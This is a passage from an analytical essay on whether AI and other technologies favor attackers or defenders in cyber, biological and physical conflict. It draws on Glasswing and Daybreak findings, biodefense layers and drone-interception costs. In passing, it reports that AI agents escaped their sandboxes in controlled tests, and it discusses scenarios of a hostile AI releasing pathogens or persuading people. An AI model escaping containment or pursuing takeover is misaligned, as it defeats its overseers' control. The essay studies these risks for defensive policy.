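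There is a lot of evidence that maintainers are overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding flaws, paused its internet bug bounty in March because AI-assisted discovery was turning up flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the Linux Foundation announced \$12.5 million in grants that month to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws reported to them. In October Anthropic said that its own human checking was still the bottleneck, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves.

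Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, which leaves the checking to the people with the least spare time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and the analysis it reports on. So maintainers can't use the firms' 94% figure to judge how many of the reports they receive are worth reading.

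That analysis comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who is scathing about the whole project. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he notes that Anthropic's public ledger of findings marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. That figure is probably too low, since Garrity himself has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and the company's dashboard gives 629 patches. But it is hard for outsiders to judge Anthropic's progress when its ledger and dashboard give such different numbers for nearly the same thing. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the May figures, saying that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

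Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let outsiders read the database without logging in. The low number could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as Garrity believes, or equally that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the project's purpose.

### Code that people can fix themselves

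OpenAI launched Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing, in May 2026. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with Codex Security, a tool that scans a company's code, tests whether an attacker could reach each flaw, and drafts a patch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reported in June that Codex Security had scanned 30,000 codebases since March, and that OpenAI's automated checks had marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed.

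OpenAI's half a million fixes and Anthropic's 629 cannot fairly be compared. OpenAI's number depends on an automatic judgment and includes findings of any importance, and organizations using its tool are often repairing code they control. Companies using Anthropic's security product also patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own code, with no volunteers or disclosure process in between. AI therefore seems to speed up repair a great deal when one organization finds the flaw, owns the program and can release the fix.

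A contest can make repairing software look easier than it is. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted. The contest tested whether a machine could write a working patch, but not whether busy volunteer maintainers would accept it or organizations such as hospitals would install it.

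Linux offers some encouragement. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches. Ten days later, the maintainers had fixed 61 flaws and had patches waiting for another 43, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on November 8 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true". The kernel has far more paid contributors than most open-source projects, so it is probably close to the best case for open-source software.

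These companies measure the last step, installation, least. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed the fix.

### What attackers could do with the same tools

An AI model that reproduces a flaw has already done part of the work of exploiting it. In the Linux test, OpenAI's agents went on to write 1,169 working exploits, which the researchers grouped into 948 distinct cases. Each one lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. An attacker would first need ordinary user access, so these exploits supply only one step of an attack.

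The whole run cost about \$1.21 million in model usage, or roughly \$1,300 for each distinct flaw that the agents could exploit. These figures leave out OpenAI's staff and the work of building the system. Even so, solid cost figures like these are rare in this subject. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. As a result, nobody can calculate the ratio of attack cost to defense cost for the cyber domain as a whole.

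Other tests measure whether a model can carry out an entire attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. In the formula for attacks with several steps, no $q_i$ is negligible for a model that can do this. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone was watching those networks for intruders, and Lohn's earlier results suggest that detection matters a great deal.

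In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, making it the company's first model to get the highest rating on its own scale. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and introduced in November, has the same rating. Test results reported by Help Net Security help explain why. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models chained several vulnerabilities to escape the isolated environments meant to contain them. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote system, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. Dragos, which secures industrial equipment, put a model on a mock power plant with almost no instructions, and it found two unknown flaws in software that manages the relays protecting the equipment.

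Most of these results come from companies describing their own products. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, which should keep it from most attackers for a while. But Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Buterin's argument needs defenders to have a head start, which may be short, and maintainers with thousands of open reports are slow to use it.

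Outside measurements are less favorable to defenders than the AI companies' own accounts. Google's threat intelligence team found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between January and October 2026, and that the number attackers were exploiting rose similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026). If defenders were gaining an advantage, disclosures should rise much faster than exploitation. The figures fit the upper half of the table better, where extra searching by both sides still helps the attacker, although they don't show how much of either increase came from AI.

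Lohn reviewed the literature and collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI would affect each. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose their targets and timing. He concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer about which side it favors.

### Organizations on the trailing edge

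Murphy and Stone think most companies don't invest in defense when the threat grows, though scaling arguments assume that defenders do. They call companies with large security teams, such as Google, "leading-edge", and those with old software, few security staff and slow procedures "trailing-edge". They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

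A patch protects only the computers it is installed on, as the 2017 WannaCry attack showed. Microsoft released the fix about two months before the attack began, but the malicious program still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed it and caused more than \$4 billion in losses. In March 2017, Equifax, an American company that holds people's credit records, learned of a serious flaw in software it used. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Equifax had a security chief and a staffed IT department, but it had not finished automating its patching or compiling an accurate inventory of its systems, both of which an audit had told it to do years earlier.

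Suppose both sides find 99% of the 100 flaws in the table, but a company installs only 60% of the patches. The attacker then has about 40 usable flaws instead of one. Better tools for finding flaws can hurt such a company, because each released patch it doesn't install shows attackers where to look.

Murphy and Stone argue that most of these companies have escaped so far because skilled attackers are scarce. If breaking into a small firm would earn criminals \$2,000 but take \$5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, they won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to \$500, the same firm becomes worth robbing. AI also lets less skilled people attempt attacks. And it may remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers, so that fewer attackers fear arrest.

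Trailing-edge companies can use AI as well, and OpenAI offers \$1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page. But credits are most useful to an organization with someone to apply for them, read the findings and change the systems. At Equifax, nobody acted on what the company already knew. Lohn also counts defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages. A hospital may have to cancel operations if an update crashes, while a criminal can simply retry a failed exploit.

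Murphy and Stone argue from incentives and don't measure how much worse off these companies have become. Their argument also depends on attackers getting capable models, and they acknowledge that some of the leading companies' investment benefits others. A clinic that keeps its records on a large provider's service gets many security fixes automatically, while one that runs its own decade-old program gets none. For clinics and firms that run their own old software, the most useful measures are probably the routine ones that Anthropic recommends alongside faster patching, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs, because they don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time.

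### What a proof can cover

Formal verification lets programmers avoid searching for flaws one at a time. The programmer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code meets it for every possible input. For whatever the specification covers, this is equivalent to the perfect bug finder in Buterin's argument.

A proof about software covers only what somebody thought to specify. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program writes data outside the space set aside for it. A proof that a program never does this would rule out the whole class, but not a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. That flaw was in how the library checked certificates, the files a browser uses to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank, and it would have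 let an attacker forge them. Ruling it out takes a second proof, that the library accepts only genuine certificates, and someone has to define "genuine" for that proof.

A proof about code also holds only if the processor and the other programs the code relies on behave as described. It covers only the version that the programmer proved, so it doesn't protect a server still running an older one. Writing specifications for old software is also hard when the people who understood it have left. AI may greatly reduce the labor of writing proofs, but it can't easily tell what a company wanted an undocumented program to do. Murphy and Stone accept that verifying all software may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but they doubt that this will help the rest soon.

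Proving that software meets its specification also doesn't stop attacks that exploit no software flaw. At one of the banks in Project Glasswing, a criminal got into a customer's email account, made spoofed phone calls and nearly obtained a fraudulent transfer of \$1.5 million, which the bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and block. The fraud could have succeeded even if every program at the bank had met its specification.

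## How well can people be defended against engineered disease?

Many biosecurity researchers call biology offense-dominant, meaning that causing an outbreak costs less than stopping one. The most detailed argument for this is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, published in August 2025 by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It describes five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers.

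### Five asymmetries

An attack with an engineered pathogen can move faster than the defense, because a pathogen copies itself while people have to design, test, manufacture and deliver vaccines. Attacking is also much cheaper. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the RAND paper, says that synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions. An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, or engineer a new one, so defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures, so defenders have to stop every attempt that could cause a pandemic.

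Defenders' advantage over attackers is better access to knowledge and materials. They have more money and better laboratories, and they can mostly work in the open. According to the blog post, this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

If an attack costs \$500,000 and the defense costs \$5 billion, the offense-defense balance is 0.0001, far worse than for the clinic with the stolen records. But that ratio assumes the defense is used against only one attack. Many defenses would also work against the next one, and some pay for themselves in peacetime. A school that filters its air against a plague should also have fewer children out with flu every winter.

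aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, argues that well-governed and well-funded synthetic biology gives defenders a speed that attackers can't match, because an attacker has to work in secret. This is plausible for research, since a vaccine laboratory can share its results with a thousand others and a terrorist cannot. It is less plausible after a release, when the pathogen spreads without any further help from the person who made it.

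The asymmetries also explain why a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally still favors attackers. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange gives the example of AI that designs new proteins. It can improve a vaccine about as easily as it can make a disease worse, but only the pathogen spreads by itself. He therefore wants funders to favor technologies that are useless to attackers. His best example is microbial forensics, which tries to determine whether someone engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from. It might deter a government that fears retaliation, but probably not someone who expects to die in the attack.

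Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the argument to a much wider audience in January 2026 with his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", because pathogens spread on their own while detection, vaccination and treatment require organized effort. According to the forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, he found it "conceivable" that better technology could shift the balance toward defense. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

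### How much AI helps a beginner

Much of this debate is driven by the fear that AI will let untrained people make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues tested a small part of that claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

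AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine finishers the trial could not have detected a modest one. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced a beginner's chances, left them unchanged or more than doubled them. The participants also used models from the middle of 2025, which are now well over a year out of date, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps a trained virologist.

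AI developers have been more worried than this result suggests. According to Moulange, OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its upcoming models would probably give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons if someone broke the safeguards. He adds that leading models had passed the thresholds that OpenAI calls "High" and Anthropic calls "ASL-3". These ratings are precautions that a developer can adopt before it has proof of danger, so they don't contradict the trial. In August 2026, RAND's Steph Guerra said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

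Guerra and colleagues list nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. These would limit access to dangerous information and materials (for example, by screening DNA orders), detect signs of misuse, and deter people from attempting an attack. All of them work best before a pathogen is released. Defense also depends on what happens once people are infected.

### Clean air

Filters and ultraviolet lamps avoid two of the asymmetries RAND describes. They work even if no one has identified the pathogen, so it matters less that the attacker can choose from 1,500 of them, and they are already running when the outbreak starts. In RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) looked for physical measures that could protect civilians against especially difficult biological threats.

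In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed. Replacing the air once a minute, or cleaning it at an equivalent rate, leaves one-sixtieth as much virus as replacing it once an hour. High-efficiency filters trap virus as air passes through a dense mat of fibers. Far-ultraviolet lamps damage the genetic material and proteins of microbes with light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which barely gets past the outer layer of dead skin. People can therefore stay in the room while the lamps are on, although the light produces some ozone and the room still needs fresh air.

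In 2022, Eadie and colleagues tested five of these lamps on airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber where ordinary ventilation changed the air three times an hour. The lamps cut the steady level of live bacteria by 98.4%, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have.

A 98% cut in airborne germs can reduce disease by less than 98%, partly because the risk of infection levels off at high doses. In a standard model, a person who breathes in a dose $D$ becomes infected with probability $1 - e^{-D}$. That probability is 99% at a dose of 5 and still 39% at a tenth of that dose. Cleaning the air therefore reduces infections with a very contagious disease by a smaller percentage than it reduces germs, at least among people who spend hours in the same room as someone who is sick.

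The other reason is coverage. If half of all transmission happened in rooms with good lamps or filters, and these prevented 98% of the transmission there, the reproduction number (R0) would fall by 49%. For Buterin's hypothetical plague, that would cut R0 from 18 to about 9, the figure he gave 80,000 Hours. His guess therefore makes sense if clean air reaches about half of the places where people infect each other.

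In the early 1940s, William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia and found far less measles among the pupils there. Later trials elsewhere mostly failed to reproduce his result, probably because the children were also catching measles outside the classroom, including on school buses.

Buterin complained in 2024 that everyone in "theoryland" agrees rooms should have air filters or germ-killing lamps, while hardly anyone is working to install them everywhere. He thought many of the neglected measures against disease needed no coercion and at most \$5 billion of government money.

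### Masks and respirators

A respirator protects its wearer anywhere, as long as she keeps it on. *The Four Pillars*, a forum post proposing a strategy against catastrophic biological risks, compares devices by protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. The protection factor is below 10 for a surgical mask and between 10 and 100 for a disposable N95. It ranges from 100 to over 1,000 for an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. A full hazmat suit with its own air supply has a protection factor of about a million, but costs thousands of dollars.

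The post favors the elastomeric respirator, which costs \$20 to \$80 and can work for six months without a filter change. That is 10 to 50 cents a day, so it can be cheaper than a disposable one. Forty million at \$50 each would cost \$2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber, as *The Four Pillars* points out. In a severe pandemic, a country might need them mainly for the people who keep its electricity, water and food supplies going.

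If two people both wear masks that let through one particle in 100, whether inhaled or exhaled, the reductions multiply and only one particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. Some respirators let exhaled air out through an unfiltered valve, so they protect other people less. A stockpile bought to stop an epidemic would therefore need masks without these valves, or with the valves covered, while one bought only to protect the wearers would not.

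People take masks off to eat, sleep and talk to their families, so even perfect masks don't reduce transmission by a factor of 10,000. If half of infections happen at those times, masks can at most halve the spread. Clean air at home would then prevent more infections than a better mask.

### Finding an outbreak early

Wastewater testing can detect an infection before anyone goes to a doctor. Most routine programs use PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but because the stretch must be chosen in advance, it can't find a virus that nobody has seen before. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, and software looks for sequences that are unfamiliar, engineered or becoming more common. But nearly all the material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so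 a laboratory has to read a huge amount of it to notice a virus that few people have.

Detection prevents infections only by letting other defenses start sooner. If an outbreak doubles every three days, finding it at a hundredth of the size at which it would otherwise have been noticed gains about 20 days. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a good search of public information, such as social media posts by people who felt ill, might have revealed Covid a month earlier. At the same doubling time, a month is ten doublings, so the response would start with about a thousandth as many infections.

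Early detection could also help against the attack in AI 2027, where an AI releases a dozen diseases that silently infect nearly everyone and then triggers them with a chemical. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that widespread real-time sequencing would make silent worldwide spread very unlikely, and would catch even attacks that combine several agents. This seems right if the sequencing is widespread and somebody acts on a warning about a virus that has not yet made anyone ill. Getting somebody to act is harder, since governments have often hesitated even after people started dying.

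In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help defend against engineered disease. AI could flag unusual patterns across records of human, animal and plant disease that different agencies keep separately, and help investigators judge whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

### Vaccines that arrive in time

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give cells the instructions for making a piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to attack. Developers can start designing one as soon as they have the virus's genetic sequence. In 2020, Moderna gave its Covid vaccine to the first trial volunteer about nine weeks after scientists published the sequence. Regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines about eleven months after publication, and most of the world waited longer for them.

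Suppose that surveillance finds an outbreak when 1,000 people are newly infected, and that each of them infects 1.8 others within five days despite every precaution other than a vaccine. There would be about 34,000 new infections every five days after 30 days, and about 127 million after 100 days. A vaccine that takes a year would arrive after the epidemic had passed through most of the population. But if the other precautions reduced the 1.8 to 1.2, there would be only about 38,000 new infections every five days after 100 days. Slowing the spread and speeding up the vaccine are therefore partial substitutes, and a country that is bad at one needs to be much better at the other.

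The vaccine also has to stop people from infecting each other. Buterin points out that the first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms more than they prevented transmission. He has more hope for nasal vaccines, which act where the virus usually enters and don't need a trained person to inject them.

Another approach is a shot or pill that people take in advance to protect against many viruses. Intercept Fund's *Ending respiratory infections* describes a hypothetical one that gives over 90% protection against over 90% of respiratory viruses. Judging from existing vaccines, the paper estimates that at most about 60% of people would realistically take the product. Multiplying the three figures gives about 49%, so even this product would only roughly halve the spread of respiratory viruses. Intercept Fund therefore wants to combine it with air disinfection.

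### Adding the layers together

The table combines the layers of defense against Buterin's plague, which has an R0 of 18 and kills 45% of the people it infects. The R0, the death rate and the first reduction, from 18 to 9, are Buterin's. The other rows assume, for illustration, that masks halve the spread, isolating infected people cuts it by 60%, and a vaccine halves what remains. The last column gives the share of people $z$ who eventually catch the disease, from the standard formula $z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$, where $R$ is the effective reproduction number. The formula assumes that people mix at random, start without immunity, and don't change their behavior.

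| Layers in place | People infected by each case | Share eventually infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | nearly 100% |
| Clean air | 9 | nearly 100% |
| Clean air and masks | 4.5 | 99% |
| Clean air, masks and isolation | 1.8 | 73% |
| All four | 0.9 | the outbreak dies out |

The first two layers cut transmission by three quarters but prevent almost no deaths in the long run, though they do delay them. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the final reduction, which brings the reproduction number below 1. At 0.9, each person infected at the start leads to about ten cases, including their own, so an attack that infected 1,000 people would end after roughly 10,000 cases and 4,500 deaths.

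If any one of clean air, masks or the vaccine fails completely, each case again infects 1.8 others and about 73% of people catch the disease. If it kills 45% of them without treatment, about a third of the population dies. If isolation fails, each case infects 2.25 others and about 85% of people catch the disease. The vaccine is the most likely to fail, since it may not exist for months, but isolation could easily fail too, because many people can't afford to stay home from work. A defense that barely works with four layers is therefore fragile, and adding a fifth might help more than perfecting any of the four.

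Buterin made a similar calculation in 2025 with larger numbers. He suggested that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediately telling infected people to quarantine could cut it by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20, and he wrote that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Estimates of the R0 of measles usually run from 12 to 18. If it is 12, a factor of 18 would be enough, since each case would infect only 0.67 others. If it is 18, each case would infect one other, which leaves no margin. With a tenfold reduction, the bottom of his range, each case would then infect 1.8 others if nobody were immune. He does say that his numbers are far from the theoretical best.

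Multiplying the factors also assumes that different people skip different precautions, but the same people may refuse masks, tests and vaccines. Suppose 60% of people take perfect precautions and 40% take none. The 40% can still infect each other, so each case among them infects 40% as many people as it would if nobody took precautions. To stop the disease spreading among them, clean air alone would have to cut the number of people each case infects without precautions from 18 to below 2.5. That is a reduction by a factor of 7.2, nearly double Buterin's factor of four. The 60% in his 2042 story in *d/acc* could therefore be enough only because filters had already prevented most transmission. This is a strong reason to spend on clean air before anything that depends on persuading people.

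Air filters don't stop pathogens that spread through food, water or mosquitoes. Buterin also says that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognize because they are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. He thinks a mirror-life attack would be unlikely to give an AI a sudden, complete victory. This matters a lot to him because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible would have less reason to hold back.

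Biological defense also depends on the other domains. Buterin says it works only if the hostile AI doesn't control the local authorities responsible for physical security, can't hack the defenses, and hasn't persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. Air filters mostly avoid the hacking problem because a fan doesn't need an internet connection, unlike a network of sensors that tells people when to stay home.

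### Money and follow-through

None of these layers protects anyone until it is funded and deployed. In an April workshop summary, CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote that the United States has strong biotechnology capacities but no evident strategy for competing, while China has both. It warned that the United States will spend the next generation chasing threats unless it changes its approach.

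In May 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a program of about \$500 million for universal vaccines made from whole killed viruses, an older method. In August it said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly the same amount. Total funding may have changed little, but the shift slows vaccine development, because killed-virus vaccine makers have to grow the virus first, while mRNA vaccine makers can start from its sequence. In January, an RNA biologist writing for War on the Rocks (2026) urged Congress to restore the mRNA research money and the Pentagon to prioritize mRNA manufacturing for biodefense. He has an interest in the outcome, having co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicine, but also direct experience, since his laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's Covid vaccine. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called the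 ability to evaluate biological risks a defensive technology in its own right and said the country had "woefully underinvested" in it.

AI companies have also started to offer help. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* reports that the stated purpose of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense effort is to "advance defensive acceleration". The effort follows OpenAI's June 2025 promise to give vetted institutions access to its most helpful models for biology. Months after the promise, Moulange wrote that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had still not benefited from any such program at any major AI company.

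He thinks defensive acceleration usually fails at this stage. Researchers publish an AI tool and claim it will speed up vaccine development, but they haven't asked vaccine developers whether they need it, and the software may take a month to get working. He wants funders to check that defenders want a tool, give them early versions, and then measure how much it helps. He proposes randomized trials with professional biological defenders, like those researchers already run with beginners. Until someone runs those trials, both sides will be much more confident than the evidence justifies about whether AI helps vaccine makers more than it helps attackers.

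## How well can territory, infrastructure and supplies be defended?

Physical defense, unlike biological defense, has a regular public count of attacks and failures. Ukraine's military publishes how many drones Russia launches and how many it stops, and analysts know roughly what the weapons on both sides cost. The counts come from one side in the war, but they are detailed enough to work out when shooting down a drone is worth the cost.

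### The price of a shot

The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the price of an interceptor divided by the price of what it stops. A ratio below 1 favors the defender, whereas in the offense-defense balance higher values do.

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies into its target and explodes. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) puts its price at \$20,000 to \$70,000, so \$35,000 is a reasonable working figure. A Patriot missile costs over \$3 million and a NASAMS missile slightly over \$1 million, according to *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

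Ukraine also builds small drones that intercept Shaheds. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* lists their price as \$3,000 to \$5,000 and their average success rate, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as 68%. If each launch has a 68% chance of success, destroying one Shahed takes about 1.5 interceptors on average, or about \$5,900 at \$4,000 each. Zelenskyy puts the cost higher, at about \$10,000 per Shahed, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*. The table does not account for missiles that miss.

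| What Ukraine fires | Cost per Shahed destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot missile | \$3,000,000 | 86 |
| NASAMS missile | \$1,000,000 | 29 |
| Interceptor drone, Zelenskyy's figure | \$10,000 | 0.29 |
| Interceptor drone, price of the drones alone | \$5,900 | 0.17 |

Despite the bad cost ratio, firing a single \$3 million missile at a Shahed is sensible if the drone has an even chance of destroying a \$10 million transformer. The ratio matters when the attacks keep coming. Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Firing one Patriot missile at each would have cost about \$19 billion, while at \$10,000 per drone the total would have been \$65 million.

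Whether an interceptor is worth its price depends partly on the price of the drone it stops. At the front, Russia uses the Lancet, which can cost \$68,000, and the much simpler Molniya, which cost about \$1,500 in May, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). A \$4,000 interceptor costs about 6% as much as a Lancet at that price, but 2.7 times as much as a Molniya. Ukraine reported stopping 91% of the 7,947 drones that Russia launched in one week, but it didn't say which weapons it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the defense was cheap.

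Ukraine now seems to make enough interceptor drones. By January 2026 it was producing 1,500 a day, about seven times Russia's average daily Shahed launches in October, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* (2026). In March the head of a Ukrainian arms industry group said that production exceeded the armed forces' needs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

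Russia responded with a faster drone. In October Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones. In the week of November 22 to 28 it stopped 77% of the jet-powered drones and 91% of the others, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. But by then nearly 60% of the drones Russia launched were jet-powered. Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 of them that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

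Speed explains much of this. A typical interceptor reaches around 300 km/h, according to *Better Late Than Never* (2026), an article from the American foreign policy institute FPRI. It can't catch anything faster from behind, so its crew has to meet a jet head-on and may get only one try. Ukraine's improvement within weeks suggests that defenders can adapt too, although a single week is weak evidence. The 91% also includes decoys, which may be easier to stop and do less damage when they get through.

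CSIS estimates that Russia spends about \$350,000 on Shahed drones for each target it hits, compared with roughly \$1 million for its most cost-effective missile. If Ukraine halved the share of Shaheds that reach their targets, the cost per target would double to \$700,000, which is still less than the missile's.

### The price of covering a place

The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the radars and crews that make a shot possible. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 report from the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates the cost of a whole system for a military base five miles square, including radars, radio jammers, handheld jammers and interceptors. Equipping the base would cost \$74 million, plus \$5 million a year for support, and the equipment would last four or five years. If the army had to add soldiers to run it, they would cost another \$6.6 million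 a year.

These costs rise in proportion to the number of bases, because a radar at one base does nothing to protect another. Equipping a hundred bases would cost \$7.4 billion. At the same price per base, covering all 824 military installations listed in a federal database would cost about \$61 billion, and that excludes civilian sites such as power stations. An attacker can also send all their drones to one place, and CBO says that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the full system.

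Jamming also fails against drones that fly by themselves or trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the operator. A mesh cover works against drones regardless of how they are controlled, and CBO estimates that it costs less than \$400,000. It can protect a hangar but not a town, and a coordinated swarm can break through it.

### Missiles with nuclear warheads

A country can survive if its defenses stop nine in ten drones, but a single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). If an enemy fires 1,000 warheads and the defense has a 99% chance of stopping each one, about ten will get through. Even at 99.9%, the chance of stopping all of them is only 37%.

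The United States has spent about \$400 billion over more than 65 years on stopping ballistic missiles. A group of physicists found that no system so far has been shown to work against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles, and they expect American capabilities to stay low for the next 15 years. They based this on scenarios in which North Korea fires one missile or ten, without the more advanced technology that Russia or China would use.

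Such a missile can be intercepted in three phases of its flight. In the last minute, as the warhead falls through the air, only interceptors very close to its target can reach it. For the 20 to 30 minutes before that, the warhead coasts through space, where light decoys such as balloons can travel alongside it because there is no air to slow them down. The remaining option is the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when the rocket is burning brightly and hasn't yet released its warhead or any decoys.

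Boost-phase interception is the most ambitious part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The interceptors would have to wait in orbit to be close enough in time. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield matching Trump's order would cost about \$1.2 trillion over 20 years. The orbiting interceptors account for 60% of that, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of \$1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. CBO's design has 7,800 of them and could engage ten missiles at once.

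Firing twice at each of ten missiles requires 20 interceptors within reach. That would take 7,800 in low orbit, because satellites there can't stay over one spot and only one in 390 would be in the right place at the right moment. The interceptors would also fall out of orbit after about five years, so keeping 7,800 up for 20 years would mean launching roughly 30,000.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, show how the number depends on the missile. An interceptor's reach $r$ is its speed multiplied by the time it has, which is the missile's burn time minus the seconds the defender needs to detect the launch and decide. When the launch area is small, a simplified version of their calculation for $n$ missiles is

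$$N \approx 4nz\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2,$$

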